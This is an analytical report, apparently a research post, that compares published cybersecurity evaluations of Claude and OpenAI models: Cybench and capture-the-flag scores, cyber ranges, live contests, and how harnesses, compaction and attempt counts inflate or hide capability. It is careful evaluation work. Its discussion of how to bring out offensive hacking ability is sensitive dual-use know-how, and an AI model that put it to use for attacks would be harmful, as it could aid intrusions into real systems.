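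### What a single success in 30 attempts can hide

Irregular's examples show that models given the same credit can differ greatly in reliability. In one web exercise, the model had to find a weakness and then complete several linked steps to recover the flag. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of its attempts, Sonnet 4 rarely succeeded, and Opus 4 succeeded in well over half.

The models also worked differently. In another web exercise, Sonnet 4 occasionally found the weakness by trying a list of common ones, while Opus 4 found it by reading the site's source code. Irregular told all the models to run several commands per turn. Opus 4 did this and learned more about its target before choosing an approach, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ran only two or three simple commands. Opus 4's advantage may therefore have come partly from following instructions better. OpenAI had blamed o1's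 low scores on a weakness in the same skill.

Both Claude 4 models strayed from their plans after small setbacks. Sonnet 4 once failed to save a script because a folder did not exist. It created the folder, but then tried something else instead of saving the script. While looking for a server on a network, it skipped more than half of the possible addresses. The models often picked the right tool and then misread its output. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) also singles out the models' difficulty following a long plan when something unexpected happens.

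### Cybench from card to card

| Published | Tasks | Attempts behind the score | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 39 | 30 | Opus 4: 22 solved; Sonnet 4: 22 solved |
| August 2025 | 35 | 30 | Opus 4.1: 18 solved; Opus 4: 16 solved |
| September–October 2025 | 37 | 10 | Sonnet 4.5: 76.5%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 35.9% |
| October 2025 | 32 | 30 | Haiku 4.5: 15 solved; Sonnet 4: 22 solved |
| November 2025 | 39 | 1 (average) | Opus 4.5: 82%; Sonnet 4.5: 60% |
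| February 2026 | 37 | 1 (average) | Opus 4.6: 93%; Opus 4.5: 79%; Sonnet 4.5: 60% |
| April 2026 | 35 | 1 (average) | Mythos Preview: 100%; Opus 4.6: 100%; Opus 4.5: 89% |

The choice of tasks greatly affected the scores. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tied at 56% in May. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* later reported that Opus 4 solved 16 of 35 tasks (46%), while Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the small model Haiku 4.5 reported that Sonnet 4 solved 22 of 32 (69%). The models had 30 attempts per task in all three cards. Comparing the two later figures would make Sonnet 4 seem much better than Opus 4.

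Dropping tasks can't fully explain the fall in Opus 4's score. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so at least 34 of the 35 used in August were also among the 39 used in May. Even if Opus 4 had solved every task that Anthropic dropped, it would still have had 17 solved tasks in August, but it had 16. Anthropic must have rerun or regraded some of the tasks. Dropping tasks could fully explain the rise in Sonnet 4's score if Sonnet 4 had failed nearly all of the dropped ones.

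Comparisons within one card avoid this problem. Opus 4.1 solved two more tasks than Opus 4, which could easily be luck, and Anthropic described the improvement as incremental. Haiku 4.5 solved seven fewer than Sonnet 4, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Anthropic tested several versions of Haiku 4.5, some trained only to be helpful, and reported results for the one that did best on most of its evaluations. The score of 15 out of 32 is therefore unlikely to understate the model's ability.

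With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic began to show how the score grew with the number of attempts. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists the model at 55%, which is probably its average for a single attempt. It reached 76.5% with ten attempts and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, passed 80% with 30. The modest gain from the extra attempts suggests that Sonnet 4.5 solved many tasks in few attempts and could hardly solve others.

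For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported the average success rate of a single attempt. According to the card, Anthropic left out one of the 40 tasks, leaving 39. The same sentence appears in the May card, and Sonnet 4.5's card used 37 tasks, so the figure of 39 may have been carried over from May.

The scores for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 changed again in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong. Opus 4.5's Cybench score rose from 79% to 89%. Anthropic had also reduced the number of tasks from 37 to 35, but even if Opus 4.5 had failed both dropped tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to about 84%. Anthropic did not specify which earlier results had these errors, so any of its 2025 Cybench scores may be somewhat too low.

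### Did the success rate double in six months?

In October 2025, Anthropic claimed to have doubled Claude's success rate on Cybench in six months. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) supports the doubling, with scores of 35.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5, both from ten attempts at each of the same 37 tasks. The 41-point gap is about twice the margin of error. The interval was closer to seven months, which is the figure in the system card.

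Two measurements don't establish a steady rate of doubling, however, and a score of 76.5% cannot double again. Progress was also uneven, as about half of the gain came with Sonnet 4.5, which beat earlier models by roughly 20 points whatever the number of attempts. It scored higher with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1, released only two months earlier, did with ten.

Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 specifically in cybersecurity, whereas it described the hacking skills of earlier models as by-products of general training. A small research team worked on finding vulnerabilities, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favored attackers, such as advanced exploitation, but finding a weakness is a large part of most capture-the-flag exercises. Some of the jump therefore came from this effort, and general progress alone might not produce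 another one like it.

Memorized solutions could also explain the improvement on Cybench. Haiku 4.5, released in the same month as the claim, had training data from as late as February 2025, half a year after Cybench came out. But Sonnet 4.5 was also tested on 23 private exercises that Anthropic developed with Irregular. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes exercises ranging from code analysis and cryptography to simulated attacks on networks. Sonnet 4.5 had the best average single-attempt score of the Claude models in every category, with the largest gains on medium and hard exercises, especially in cryptography. It scored close to zero on the expert level. Memorization is therefore unlikely to account for most of the improvement on Cybench.

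### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5

The scores that rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 come from the same tasks, with ten attempts for both models. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also attempted one set of tasks, and the single-attempt score rose from 60% to 82%. For independent samples, a 22-point gap on 39 tasks is just outside the margin of error, and the 19-point gap in the February 2026 card is just inside it. The margin is narrower here because both models attempted the same tasks, so Opus 4.5 was very probably better.

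The two gains can't be added, because one is for ten attempts and the other is for one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's single-attempt score can't have been higher than the 35.9% it scored with ten attempts. So if Anthropic used the same 37 tasks in October 2025 and February 2026, the single-attempt score rose by at least 43 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5.

The evidence for the separate categories is less firm. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, Anthropic enlarged the cryptography category from 4 exercises to 22 and cut pwn from 13 to 9. For Sonnet 4.5, it charted average success rates on the 23 private exercises instead of counting solved ones. For Opus 4.5, it went back to counting solved exercises. The text of that card still describes the 58 exercises from May, but the totals under the charts add up to 50. The network category has four exercises in the text and six in the chart.

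The harness is a further uncertainty. The cards from this period describe nearly identical tools, but Anthropic warned in September that looser token limits, better harnesses and more attempts might bring out considerably more ability than its tests had captured. On CyberGym, a public benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% with one attempt and a $2 spending limit, and 66.7% with 30 attempts and no spending limit. The average attempt in the longer test cost $1.53, so most of the gain probably came from the extra attempts rather than from higher spending on each one.

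### Networks without a special harness

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved no network exercises and had completed cyber ranges only with the Incalmo harness. In May 2025, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 became the first Claude models to solve a network exercise without such help. (The Opus 4.5 card uses the same words to credit Opus 4.5 with the first such solve, probably because Anthropic reused the passage from the May card.) With Incalmo, Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three ranges.

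For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic decided that its models had improved enough to try the ranges without Incalmo. The models worked from an ordinary command line on Kali Linux and had five trials on each range. Anthropic counted a trial as successful if the model obtained at least one of the network's critical assets, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed to extract all of the target data. Because the new test gave less help but had a less demanding success criterion, its results can't be compared with the earlier ones.

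The new test was also run on older Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 consistently outperformed Sonnet 4 and obtained assets on a 30-machine network where every earlier model had failed. No model obtained any assets on five other ranges, which Anthropic took as a sign of a critical gap in Sonnet 4.5's ability to carry out an operation mostly by itself.

Sonnet 4.5 failed all 25 trials across five ranges, so its average chance of success there was probably below about 11%, at least with this harness and budget. Five failures on one range would be weak evidence on their own, since a model with a 45% chance per trial would fail all five about one time in twenty.

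### Claude in live competitions

Anthropic entered Claude in seven live contests between February and June 2025. At HackTheBox, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges and placed 30th of 161 teams and fourth of the eight AI teams. Speed counted toward the ranking, and the researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time. No AI team solved the challenge Claude missed, and only about 14% of the human teams did.

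In June, Claude took part in an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb for technology companies. It solved 13 of 30 exercises in the first hour and climbed to fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and finished 39th out of about 180 teams. Similarly, additional attempts on Cybench helped Sonnet 4.5 with some tasks but not with others.

Two of the seven contests were rounds of a college competition in which teams defend a network against live attackers. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in a qualifier and 6th of 9 in the regional round. These placings somewhat overstate its performance, because the attackers went after Claude less aggressively in the qualifier, and in the regional round it did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. It also failed in ways that a human would not. One server played an aquarium animation at every login, which filled Claude's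 context window with pictures of fish and made it lose track of the login attempt.

By April 2026, AI models were commonly used in capture-the-flag contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a consistently fast entry that ran several models in parallel, with GPT-5.4-mini for the easiest exercises and Claude Opus 4.6 for those needing the deepest reasoning. Another model passed useful discoveries between them. AI still could not solve most exercises by itself at the hardest contests, such as hxp and DEF CON, although it could apparently solve hxp's cryptography exercises by December 2025.

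### Judging risk without a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still set no formal threshold for hacking, so the company compared the results with the kinds of attack that worried it most. It asked whether a model could greatly increase the number of attacks by unskilled criminals, or help a state with few resources operate like the most advanced hacking groups. It concluded that Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not have catastrophically dangerous abilities.

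In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic explained why it had not set a threshold. Its policy defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. No cyberattack had done that, and Anthropic was very unsure whether one could.

That uncertainty is a fair reason not to commit to a fixed response at a fixed score. But the definition leaves out one of the dangers Anthropic itself lists. In May, Anthropic estimated that cyberattacks directly cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, while the average attack on a large company did damage in the millions or tens of millions. A model that made attacks of that size much more common could do enormous harm even if no single attack counted as a catastrophe.

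In September, outside experts who tried to misuse Sonnet 4.5 found that it could not conduct advanced or mostly autonomous operations. Two months later, Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.5 card that it had disrupted GTG-1002, a campaign it judged to be state-sponsored espionage partly automated by AI, and had stopped criminals who were using models for extortion. The experts' finding is consistent with these cases, since human operators can supply the planning that a model lacks.

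American and British government institutes tested Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 before launch. Anthropic did not commission new government tests of Opus 4.1, which it considered a small update, or of Haiku 4.5, which it did not consider a frontier model.

### Saturation in 2026

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 exercises, with 30 attempts at each: 13 of 13 in web, 16 of 18 in cryptography, 5 of 7 in pwn, 6 of 6 in reverse engineering and 5 of 5 in network. The improvement over Opus 4 is clearest in cryptography. If Anthropic took the 18 cryptography exercises from the 22 it used in May 2025, Opus 4 had solved at most 8 of them.

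Opus 4.6 also solved every Cybench task it attempted when given 30 tries at each, and it averaged 93% on single attempts. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated. The company still had no formal threshold, but it concluded that models were becoming useful for many serious hacking tasks, and it introduced faster detection of misuse. CAISI spent a week with the model and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

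Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of its Cybench tasks in each of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score once the grading errors were corrected, so Cybench could no longer distinguish the two models. They did differ on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83% on single attempts at the 1,507 tasks and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a gap about five times the margin of error.

Anthropic said it was considering whether to report capture-the-flag scores for future models, because tests on real software measured their ability better. One of its new tests used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had since fixed. A model had five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes, and had to turn a flaw into a working exploit against a version of the browser without some of its usual defenses. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the successful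 runs relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts provided much less information than 250 independent tests would have. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did best.

Outside testers with an early version of Mythos Preview reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a cyber range that imitated industrial control systems. AISI, the British institute, also published results for the model on its own exercises and ranges.

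Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It summarizes their hacking ability using four tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym), which do not include Cybench.

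## OpenAI's harder task set, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI rebuilt its collection of capture-the-flag exercises and made it much harder, so even unchanged models scored lower than before. GPT-5 scored 27% on the new exercises in August, while o3 had scored 59% on the old ones in April. On the new exercises, the two models did about equally well.

### The new exercises

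OpenAI introduced a harder task set with ChatGPT agent, which it released on 17 July. The agent combines deep research's web searching with control of a browser and a command line. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI added more recent exercises, balanced the types of exercise across difficulty levels, and removed some that were trivial or did not test meaningful hacking skills. Otherwise the test looked the same as in April. OpenAI warned that the scores were "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards because models scored "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set.

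OpenAI also tested two older models, o3 and o4-mini, on the new exercises. It had not retested o1 when it repaired broken exercises in January, so the comparison between o1 and o3-mini is weak.

Removing trivial exercises probably accounts for only part of the drop. Suppose the old professional tier had 80 exercises and o3 had solved 47. OpenAI would have had to remove 33 of those 47 to lower o3's score to 30% through removals alone. It is unlikely that so many professional exercises were trivial, so the added ones must also have been harder for o3.

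Contest organizers may have been writing harder exercises, but o3 may also have seen solutions to some of the older ones in training. Lee and colleagues' comparison of old and live exercises gave suggestive evidence of this kind of effect. If memorized solutions helped o3 score 59% in April, that score was too high and the new one is the better measure of its ability. OpenAI could have tested this by reporting scores for old and new exercises separately, but it did not.

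As in April, OpenAI focused on results without browsing. ChatGPT agent did slightly better than o3 and o4-mini on the collegiate tier and slightly worse on the other two tiers. OpenAI called the three models comparable at every level. This is surprising for the professional tier, where o3 had led o4-mini by 18 points in April. The lead seems to be much smaller on the new set, which fits Irregular's tests that spring, when o3 and o4-mini each solved 23 of 36 exercises.

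### What "30–50% lower" means

OpenAI did not specify whether it meant 30–50% of a model's old score or 30–50 percentage points. The two readings give quite different results:

| Model and tier | Old set | New set, relative drop | New set, drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high school | 89% | 45–62% | 39–59% |
| o3, collegiate | 68% | 34–48% | 18–38% |
| o3, professional | 59% | 30–41% | 9–29% |
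| o4-mini, professional | 41% | 21–29% | 0–11% |

OpenAI plotted the new scores as bars in both the July and August cards, without stating the numbers. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) provides the best numerical clue, quoting OpenAI's figure of 27% for GPT-5 in August. The article does not name the tier, but it was probably the professional one. Oege de Moor and Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW describe GPT-5's bars in the August chart as slightly below o3's. That would put o3 at around 30% on the new professional tier, compared with 59% on the old one.

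OpenAI most likely meant a relative drop, provided the 27% is a professional-tier score from the same set of exercises. o3's score of around 30% fits either reading, since it is at the bottom of one range and just above the top of the other, but o4-mini's result helps decide between them. If the drop was in points, o4-mini scored at most 11% on the professional tier, and ChatGPT agent could hardly have been comparable to both o4-mini and o3. If the drop was relative, o4-mini scored between 21% and 29%, close enough to o3 for OpenAI's description to make sense.

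### GPT-5's flat result

GPT-5, released on 7 August, uses a router to send each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The capture-the-flag results are for the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI treats as the successors to o3 and o4-mini respectively. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the two GPT-5 models did about equally well and did not improve on earlier models. ChatGPT agent still had the highest score on the collegiate tier, and o3 still had the highest on the professional tier.

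The drop from 59% to 27% on the professional tier comes from the harder exercises, which a test of statistical significance would not reveal. If each version of the tier had 80 exercises, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 points, and the gap is 32. It would also be wrong to conclude that GPT-5, at 27%, was only slightly better than o3-mini, which scored 21% on the old set in January.

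Results on the two sets can be compared only through the models that OpenAI ran on both. o3 was far better than o3-mini on the old professional exercises, and GPT-5 was about as good as o3 on the new ones, so GPT-5 was almost certainly much better than o3-mini too, though by how much is unknown. Scaling GPT-5's score up by the ratio of o3's two scores would give it a score in the fifties on the old exercises, but this assumes that both models' scores would fall by the same proportion between the old set and the new one.

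The similar scores also don't rule out a modest improvement from o3 to GPT-5. With 80 exercises and scores near 30%, the difference between the two models has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, or about 10 if their results on the same exercises had a correlation of 0.5.

OpenAI's own confidence intervals may make such comparisons look more certain than they are. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper by OpenAI researchers from the same month (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes how they calculated intervals for pass@12. They repeatedly drew samples from the attempts at each exercise, with replacement, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the resulting scores. They call these 95% intervals, but 90% of the results lie between those percentiles. Sampling with replacement also means the same attempt can appear more than once. For an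 exercise with one success in 16 attempts, a sample of 12 contains the success only 54% of the time, compared with 75% under the standard pass@12 formula. The intervals therefore tend to be too low, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the method can produce skewed intervals.

GPT-5's safety training might have lowered its score as well. OpenAI had trained it to give safe, high-level answers to some requests that earlier models would have refused, and named cybersecurity as one area where this approach was useful. Such answers earn no credit in hacking tests. OpenAI identified results from a helpful-only version of GPT-5 in its biology tests, but it labeled the hacking results only as gpt-5-thinking. Wallace and colleagues found that o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in their hacking tests, but OpenAI gave no refusal rate for GPT-5.

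### What the exercises reward

Wallace and colleagues also give a rare detail about OpenAI's exercises, which came from competitions including CSAW, SekaiCTF and Google CTF. They say their tests are the ones in the o3 system card, so these may be the old set rather than the new one. To find out how much an attacker could improve the hacking ability of gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, they trained it on 264 exercises from outside the professional tier. Its score on the professional exercises rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's.

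Most of the observed failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too soon. If the same was true of GPT-5, its score depended heavily on how persistently it worked. The cyber range results offer some evidence for this.

In the same experiment, the researchers let gpt-oss browse the web but blocked every site they could find that carried solutions, as well as pages containing an exercise's flag or, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. This supports OpenAI's earlier conclusion that deep research scored higher with browsing mostly because it found solutions online.

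### Five scenarios and 30 trials

In July the cyber range still had only two scenarios, the online retailer and the simpler one with two machines. ChatGPT agent solved neither, whether it was given only the objective or a rough plan. With a plan for the retailer scenario, ChatGPT agent and the other models reliably found login details for the web server but could not take control of the server.

For GPT-5, OpenAI added three scenarios. One required the model to establish remote control of an isolated machine, one took place in a cloud network, and one required the model to link a series of simple weaknesses. OpenAI rated all three "light", like the two-machine scenario, and rated the retailer scenario "medium". It also dropped the runs in which models received part of the solution code, because those runs had become too easy.

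OpenAI also increased the number of trials, running every scenario 30 times. ChatGPT agent, which had failed all 16 earlier trials of the two-machine scenario, solved it once in 30. OpenAI attributed the better result to the extra trials. This is plausible, because a model that succeeds one time in 30 on average has a 58% chance of failing 16 trials in a row.

Because OpenAI reports pass@12, a single success can make a large difference to the score. These are the results for the two-machine scenario without help, with pass@12 calculated by the standard formula:

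| Model | Successes in 30 trials | Pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0 | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0 | 0% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1 | 40% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 2 | 65% |

No model solved any of the other four scenarios without help. All four models could have had the same ability, since the differences in the table could easily be luck. A model with a 3% chance of success per trial would fail all 30 trials about 40% of the time and succeed at least twice about 23% of the time.

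### Why the smaller model did better

gpt-5-thinking-mini compared more favorably with the other models when they received a rough plan. It solved the two-machine scenario consistently and two of the new light scenarios a few times, and it was the first model to solve the retailer scenario. The larger gpt-5-thinking solved only two light scenarios, and only infrequently, which was slightly better than o3 but worse than ChatGPT agent.

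OpenAI thought the likely reason was that gpt-5-thinking usually worked for a shorter time than the smaller model. A range scenario has many stages, so a model that stops early will fail even if it could have handled the next stage. Working longer would matter less on single exercises, where the two models did about equally well. OpenAI did not report testing this explanation by making the larger model continue for longer.

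If this explanation is correct, gpt-5-thinking's range results reflect when it tended to stop more than the limits of its hacking ability. An attacker could try to keep it going with a different prompt or harness. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, saw similar behavior. Its *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes cases in which GPT-5 identified the right approach but failed to pursue it, sometimes because it did not believe the approach would work.

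These results did not convince OpenAI that the smaller model was dangerous. The model solved only one scenario alone, which required little depth in any hacking skill, and needed substantial help with the others. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for the range but expected a security professional to solve every scenario, so the models still appeared well below that level.

### Pattern Labs found an improvement

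Pattern Labs gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns on each exercise, ran each exercise several times, and used prompts and tools meant to bring out its full ability. GPT-5 averaged a 51% success rate at evading detection, 49% at attacking simulated networks, and 35% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Pattern Labs had tested o3 in the same three areas in April.

| Difficulty | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
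| Easy | 16 of 19 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 7 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Hard | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Both suites had 36 exercises. Pattern Labs may have used the same exercises both times and reclassified one from easy to medium, but the GPT-5 card does not confirm this. GPT-5 solved 25 in total and o3 solved 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Pattern Labs based its conclusion that GPT-5 was better than o3 on more than these totals. GPT-5 solved several exercises that o3 had failed, did better on exercises that both could solve, and made significant progress on some hard ones without finishing them. One of the newly solved exercises involved a simulated network of four machines. GPT-5 initially tried a direct attack, which failed, so it explored the network, worked out how the machines communicated, and found another way to the flag.

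OpenAI's test could have missed improvements like these. It gives no credit for partial progress, and pass@12 hides most gains in reliability. If a model's chance of solving an exercise rises from 30% to 60% per attempt, its average success rate doubles, but its pass@12 rises only from about 99% to nearly 100%.

The two tests also cover different skills. In Pattern Labs' tests, GPT-5 did best at evading detection and attacking networks, but OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises have no categories for either. GPT-5's lowest success rate at Pattern Labs was in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the area closest to OpenAI's exercises. The difference in skills would explain why the results disagree if GPT-5's gains over o3 were also concentrated in evasion and network attacks, but the GPT-5 card does not give o3's success rates by area.

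The results are therefore compatible. GPT-5 was probably somewhat better than o3 at hacking, particularly in how reliably it solved exercises within its reach, but not by enough to show clearly in OpenAI's test. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help, as it had concluded about o3.

*XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports a much larger improvement. XBOW sells automated security testing, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result. Its harness gives models specialized tools and uses a central coordinator to direct a team of agents. When XBOW replaced a combination of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini with GPT-5, the success rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The median number of steps to produce a working exploit fell from 24 to 17.

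XBOW compared GPT-5 with other companies' models and published no score for o3, so this does not contradict OpenAI's result. De Moor and Ziegler mention that o3 had not worked well in their system, which suggests that GPT-5's advantage over o3 depends on the harness. They say GPT-5 succeeded partly because it could write long, correct sequences of commands in a single step. This may also have helped GPT-5 at Pattern Labs, which limited the number of turns.

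### A threshold on a moving scale

OpenAI rated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 below High for cybersecurity. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent* called OpenAI's elicitation "dubious" and said it was very unclear what results would worry the company. The first criticism is hard to assess from the July card, but the second is fair, since OpenAI still had not published the capture-the-flag score that would count toward a High rating.

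To test whether more attempts alone could bring gpt-oss to "high capability levels" on capture-the-flag exercises, Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional tier. This suggests that the cutoff for High may have been 75%, which would explain why deep research fell short with 70% in February. But the inference is uncertain, because they refer in a chart caption to a 50% level of "professional human" performance instead.

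The new exercises made the cutoff harder to reach, whatever it was. A model that scored 75% on the old professional tier might score only 38–53% on the new one if the drop was proportional. To keep the same standard, OpenAI would have had to lower the cutoff when it changed the exercises, and it doesn't mention doing so in either card's cybersecurity section.

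## OpenAI's coding models and the rise to 76%, September 2025 onward

Three months after GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's professional exercises, an OpenAI model built for programming scored 76%. The exercises were probably the same, so this comparison is better than most comparisons between OpenAI's earlier cards. But the newer model could work much longer on each attempt, and Irregular found no improvement over GPT-5 when it tested the newer model on other exercises.

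### From 27% to 76%

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for its coding agent Codex, in September 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed in November. A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) shows GPT-5-Codex scoring about 50% and Codex-Max 76%. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), posted on 10 December, compares the 76% with GPT-5's 27% to show how quickly hacking ability was improving.

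OpenAI still ran 16 rollouts per exercise and reported pass@12. It stopped reporting the high school and collegiate tiers, citing the rise in capabilities. Those tiers had sometimes helped with comparisons, as with GPT-4.5 and o3-mini.

The card lists changes to OpenAI's cybersecurity tests since April 2025. The only listed change to the capture-the-flag exercises is the replacement of the set in July, before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI may also have made small unlisted repairs, as it had before January 2025, but they would hardly account for a rise of 49 points.

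OpenAI probably did not retest GPT-5 under the November conditions. It dates GPT-5's 27% score to August and does not mention a newer run. It also did not test GPT-5 or GPT-5-Codex on the cyber range scenarios it added in November, so it evidently did not retest older models routinely.

The rise is too large to be luck. The score rose 23 points, from 27% to 50%, and then another 26 points, to 76%. If the professional tier had 80 exercises, the margin of error for each increase would be about 15 points.

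### Compaction

Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to use compaction, in which a model condenses its working history and continues in a fresh context window. A hacking attempt can quickly fill a window, because the model tries many approaches and a single command may print pages of output. OpenAI let Codex-Max use up to ten windows so that a full one would not end an attempt that was still making progress.

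This changes what counts as an attempt. Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of solving an exercise in each window. Its chance of solving the exercise within 12 attempts is 46% with one window per attempt and 99.8% with ten. Real windows are not independent. A model that remembers what it has ruled out should do better than one that starts over, while a model stuck on a wrong idea may waste all ten windows. But the example shows how much a score can rise while the number of attempts stays at 12.

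Compaction is a real improvement from an attacker's point of view, since OpenAI trained the model to use it. But it makes progress harder to interpret, because GPT-5 might also have scored higher with more room to work. Axios reported that OpenAI linked the recent gains particularly to models working longer on their own, which the company said was "paving the way for brute force attacks".

It is unclear how much of the rise came from compaction. A score for Codex-Max limited to one context window would have helped to show this, but OpenAI did not publish one. GPT-5-Codex had already gained about 23 points over GPT-5 without being trained for compaction. In August, OpenAI had suspected that GPT-5 did poorly on the cyber range because it stopped too early, and a model trained on long programming tasks may keep working for longer.

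Two outside groups tried Codex-Max with compaction on other kinds of tasks and saw little benefit. METR did not find that the model performed significantly better with compaction than with METR's usual harness, though it had limited time to test this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, turned compaction on for every task setup in which at least one attempt had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance improved slightly overall but fell in some settings. Hacking may benefit more because command output fills the context window quickly. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that compaction explains all of the 26-point gain from GPT-5-Codex to Codex-Max.

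### Irregular's test

Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) found that Codex-Max had "similar or slightly reduced" hacking ability compared with GPT-5.

| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| **Total** | **29 of 41** | **26 of 41** |

The apparent decline could easily be due to chance. Even if GPT-5 solved every exercise that Codex-Max solved and three more, two equally good models would produce a result this one-sided one time in four.

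Chance is a less plausible explanation for the lack of improvement on Irregular's exercises. Codex-Max scored 76% on OpenAI's exercises, up from GPT-5's 27%, which is equivalent to solving two thirds of those GPT-5 had failed. Solving two thirds of the 12 Irregular exercises that GPT-5 had failed would have added about 8, for a total of about 37.

The type of exercise explains only part of the disagreement between the two tests. Irregular tests network attacks and evasion, which OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises don't cover. Codex-Max averaged 37% on network attacks and 43% on evasion, while GPT-5 had averaged 49% and 51% in August. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the area closest to OpenAI's exercises, Codex-Max averaged 41% and GPT-5 had averaged 35%, a much smaller gain than in OpenAI's test. Irregular had also added five exercises to its suite since August, which makes these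 averages hard to compare.

Memorized solutions could have raised the score on OpenAI's exercises, which are public. OpenAI did not report checking for this in its capture-the-flag results.

The harness is the most likely explanation. Irregular had software for using compaction but too little time to experiment with it, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model might have done better if the feature had been fully used. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, asked why OpenAI couldn't have waited a few more days for Irregular to try it.

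Irregular's next test supports this explanation. In December it tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes as around the same level as Codex-Max in cybersecurity. Irregular gave GPT-5.2 up to 1,000 turns per exercise, up from 50 for GPT-5 in August. It averaged 100% on network attacks, 83% on vulnerabilities and 73% on evasion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) implies that GPT-5.2 also solved four of Irregular's five hard exercises, whereas Codex-Max had solved none of six.

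If OpenAI was right that the two models were about equally capable, Irregular's November test greatly understated what Codex-Max could do. OpenAI did not publish the turn limit for that test, so the shortfall may have come from too few turns, the limited use of compaction, or both.

### Why 76% did not count as High

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

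In December, OpenAI described a High model more concretely, as one that can develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems. The second condition seems easier to meet than the original one, because a model can assist with an intrusion without automating it.

OpenAI had looked at past incidents that caused severe harm in either of these ways and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tested the first skill with capture-the-flag exercises and the second with its cyber range. To test consistency, it added CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications.

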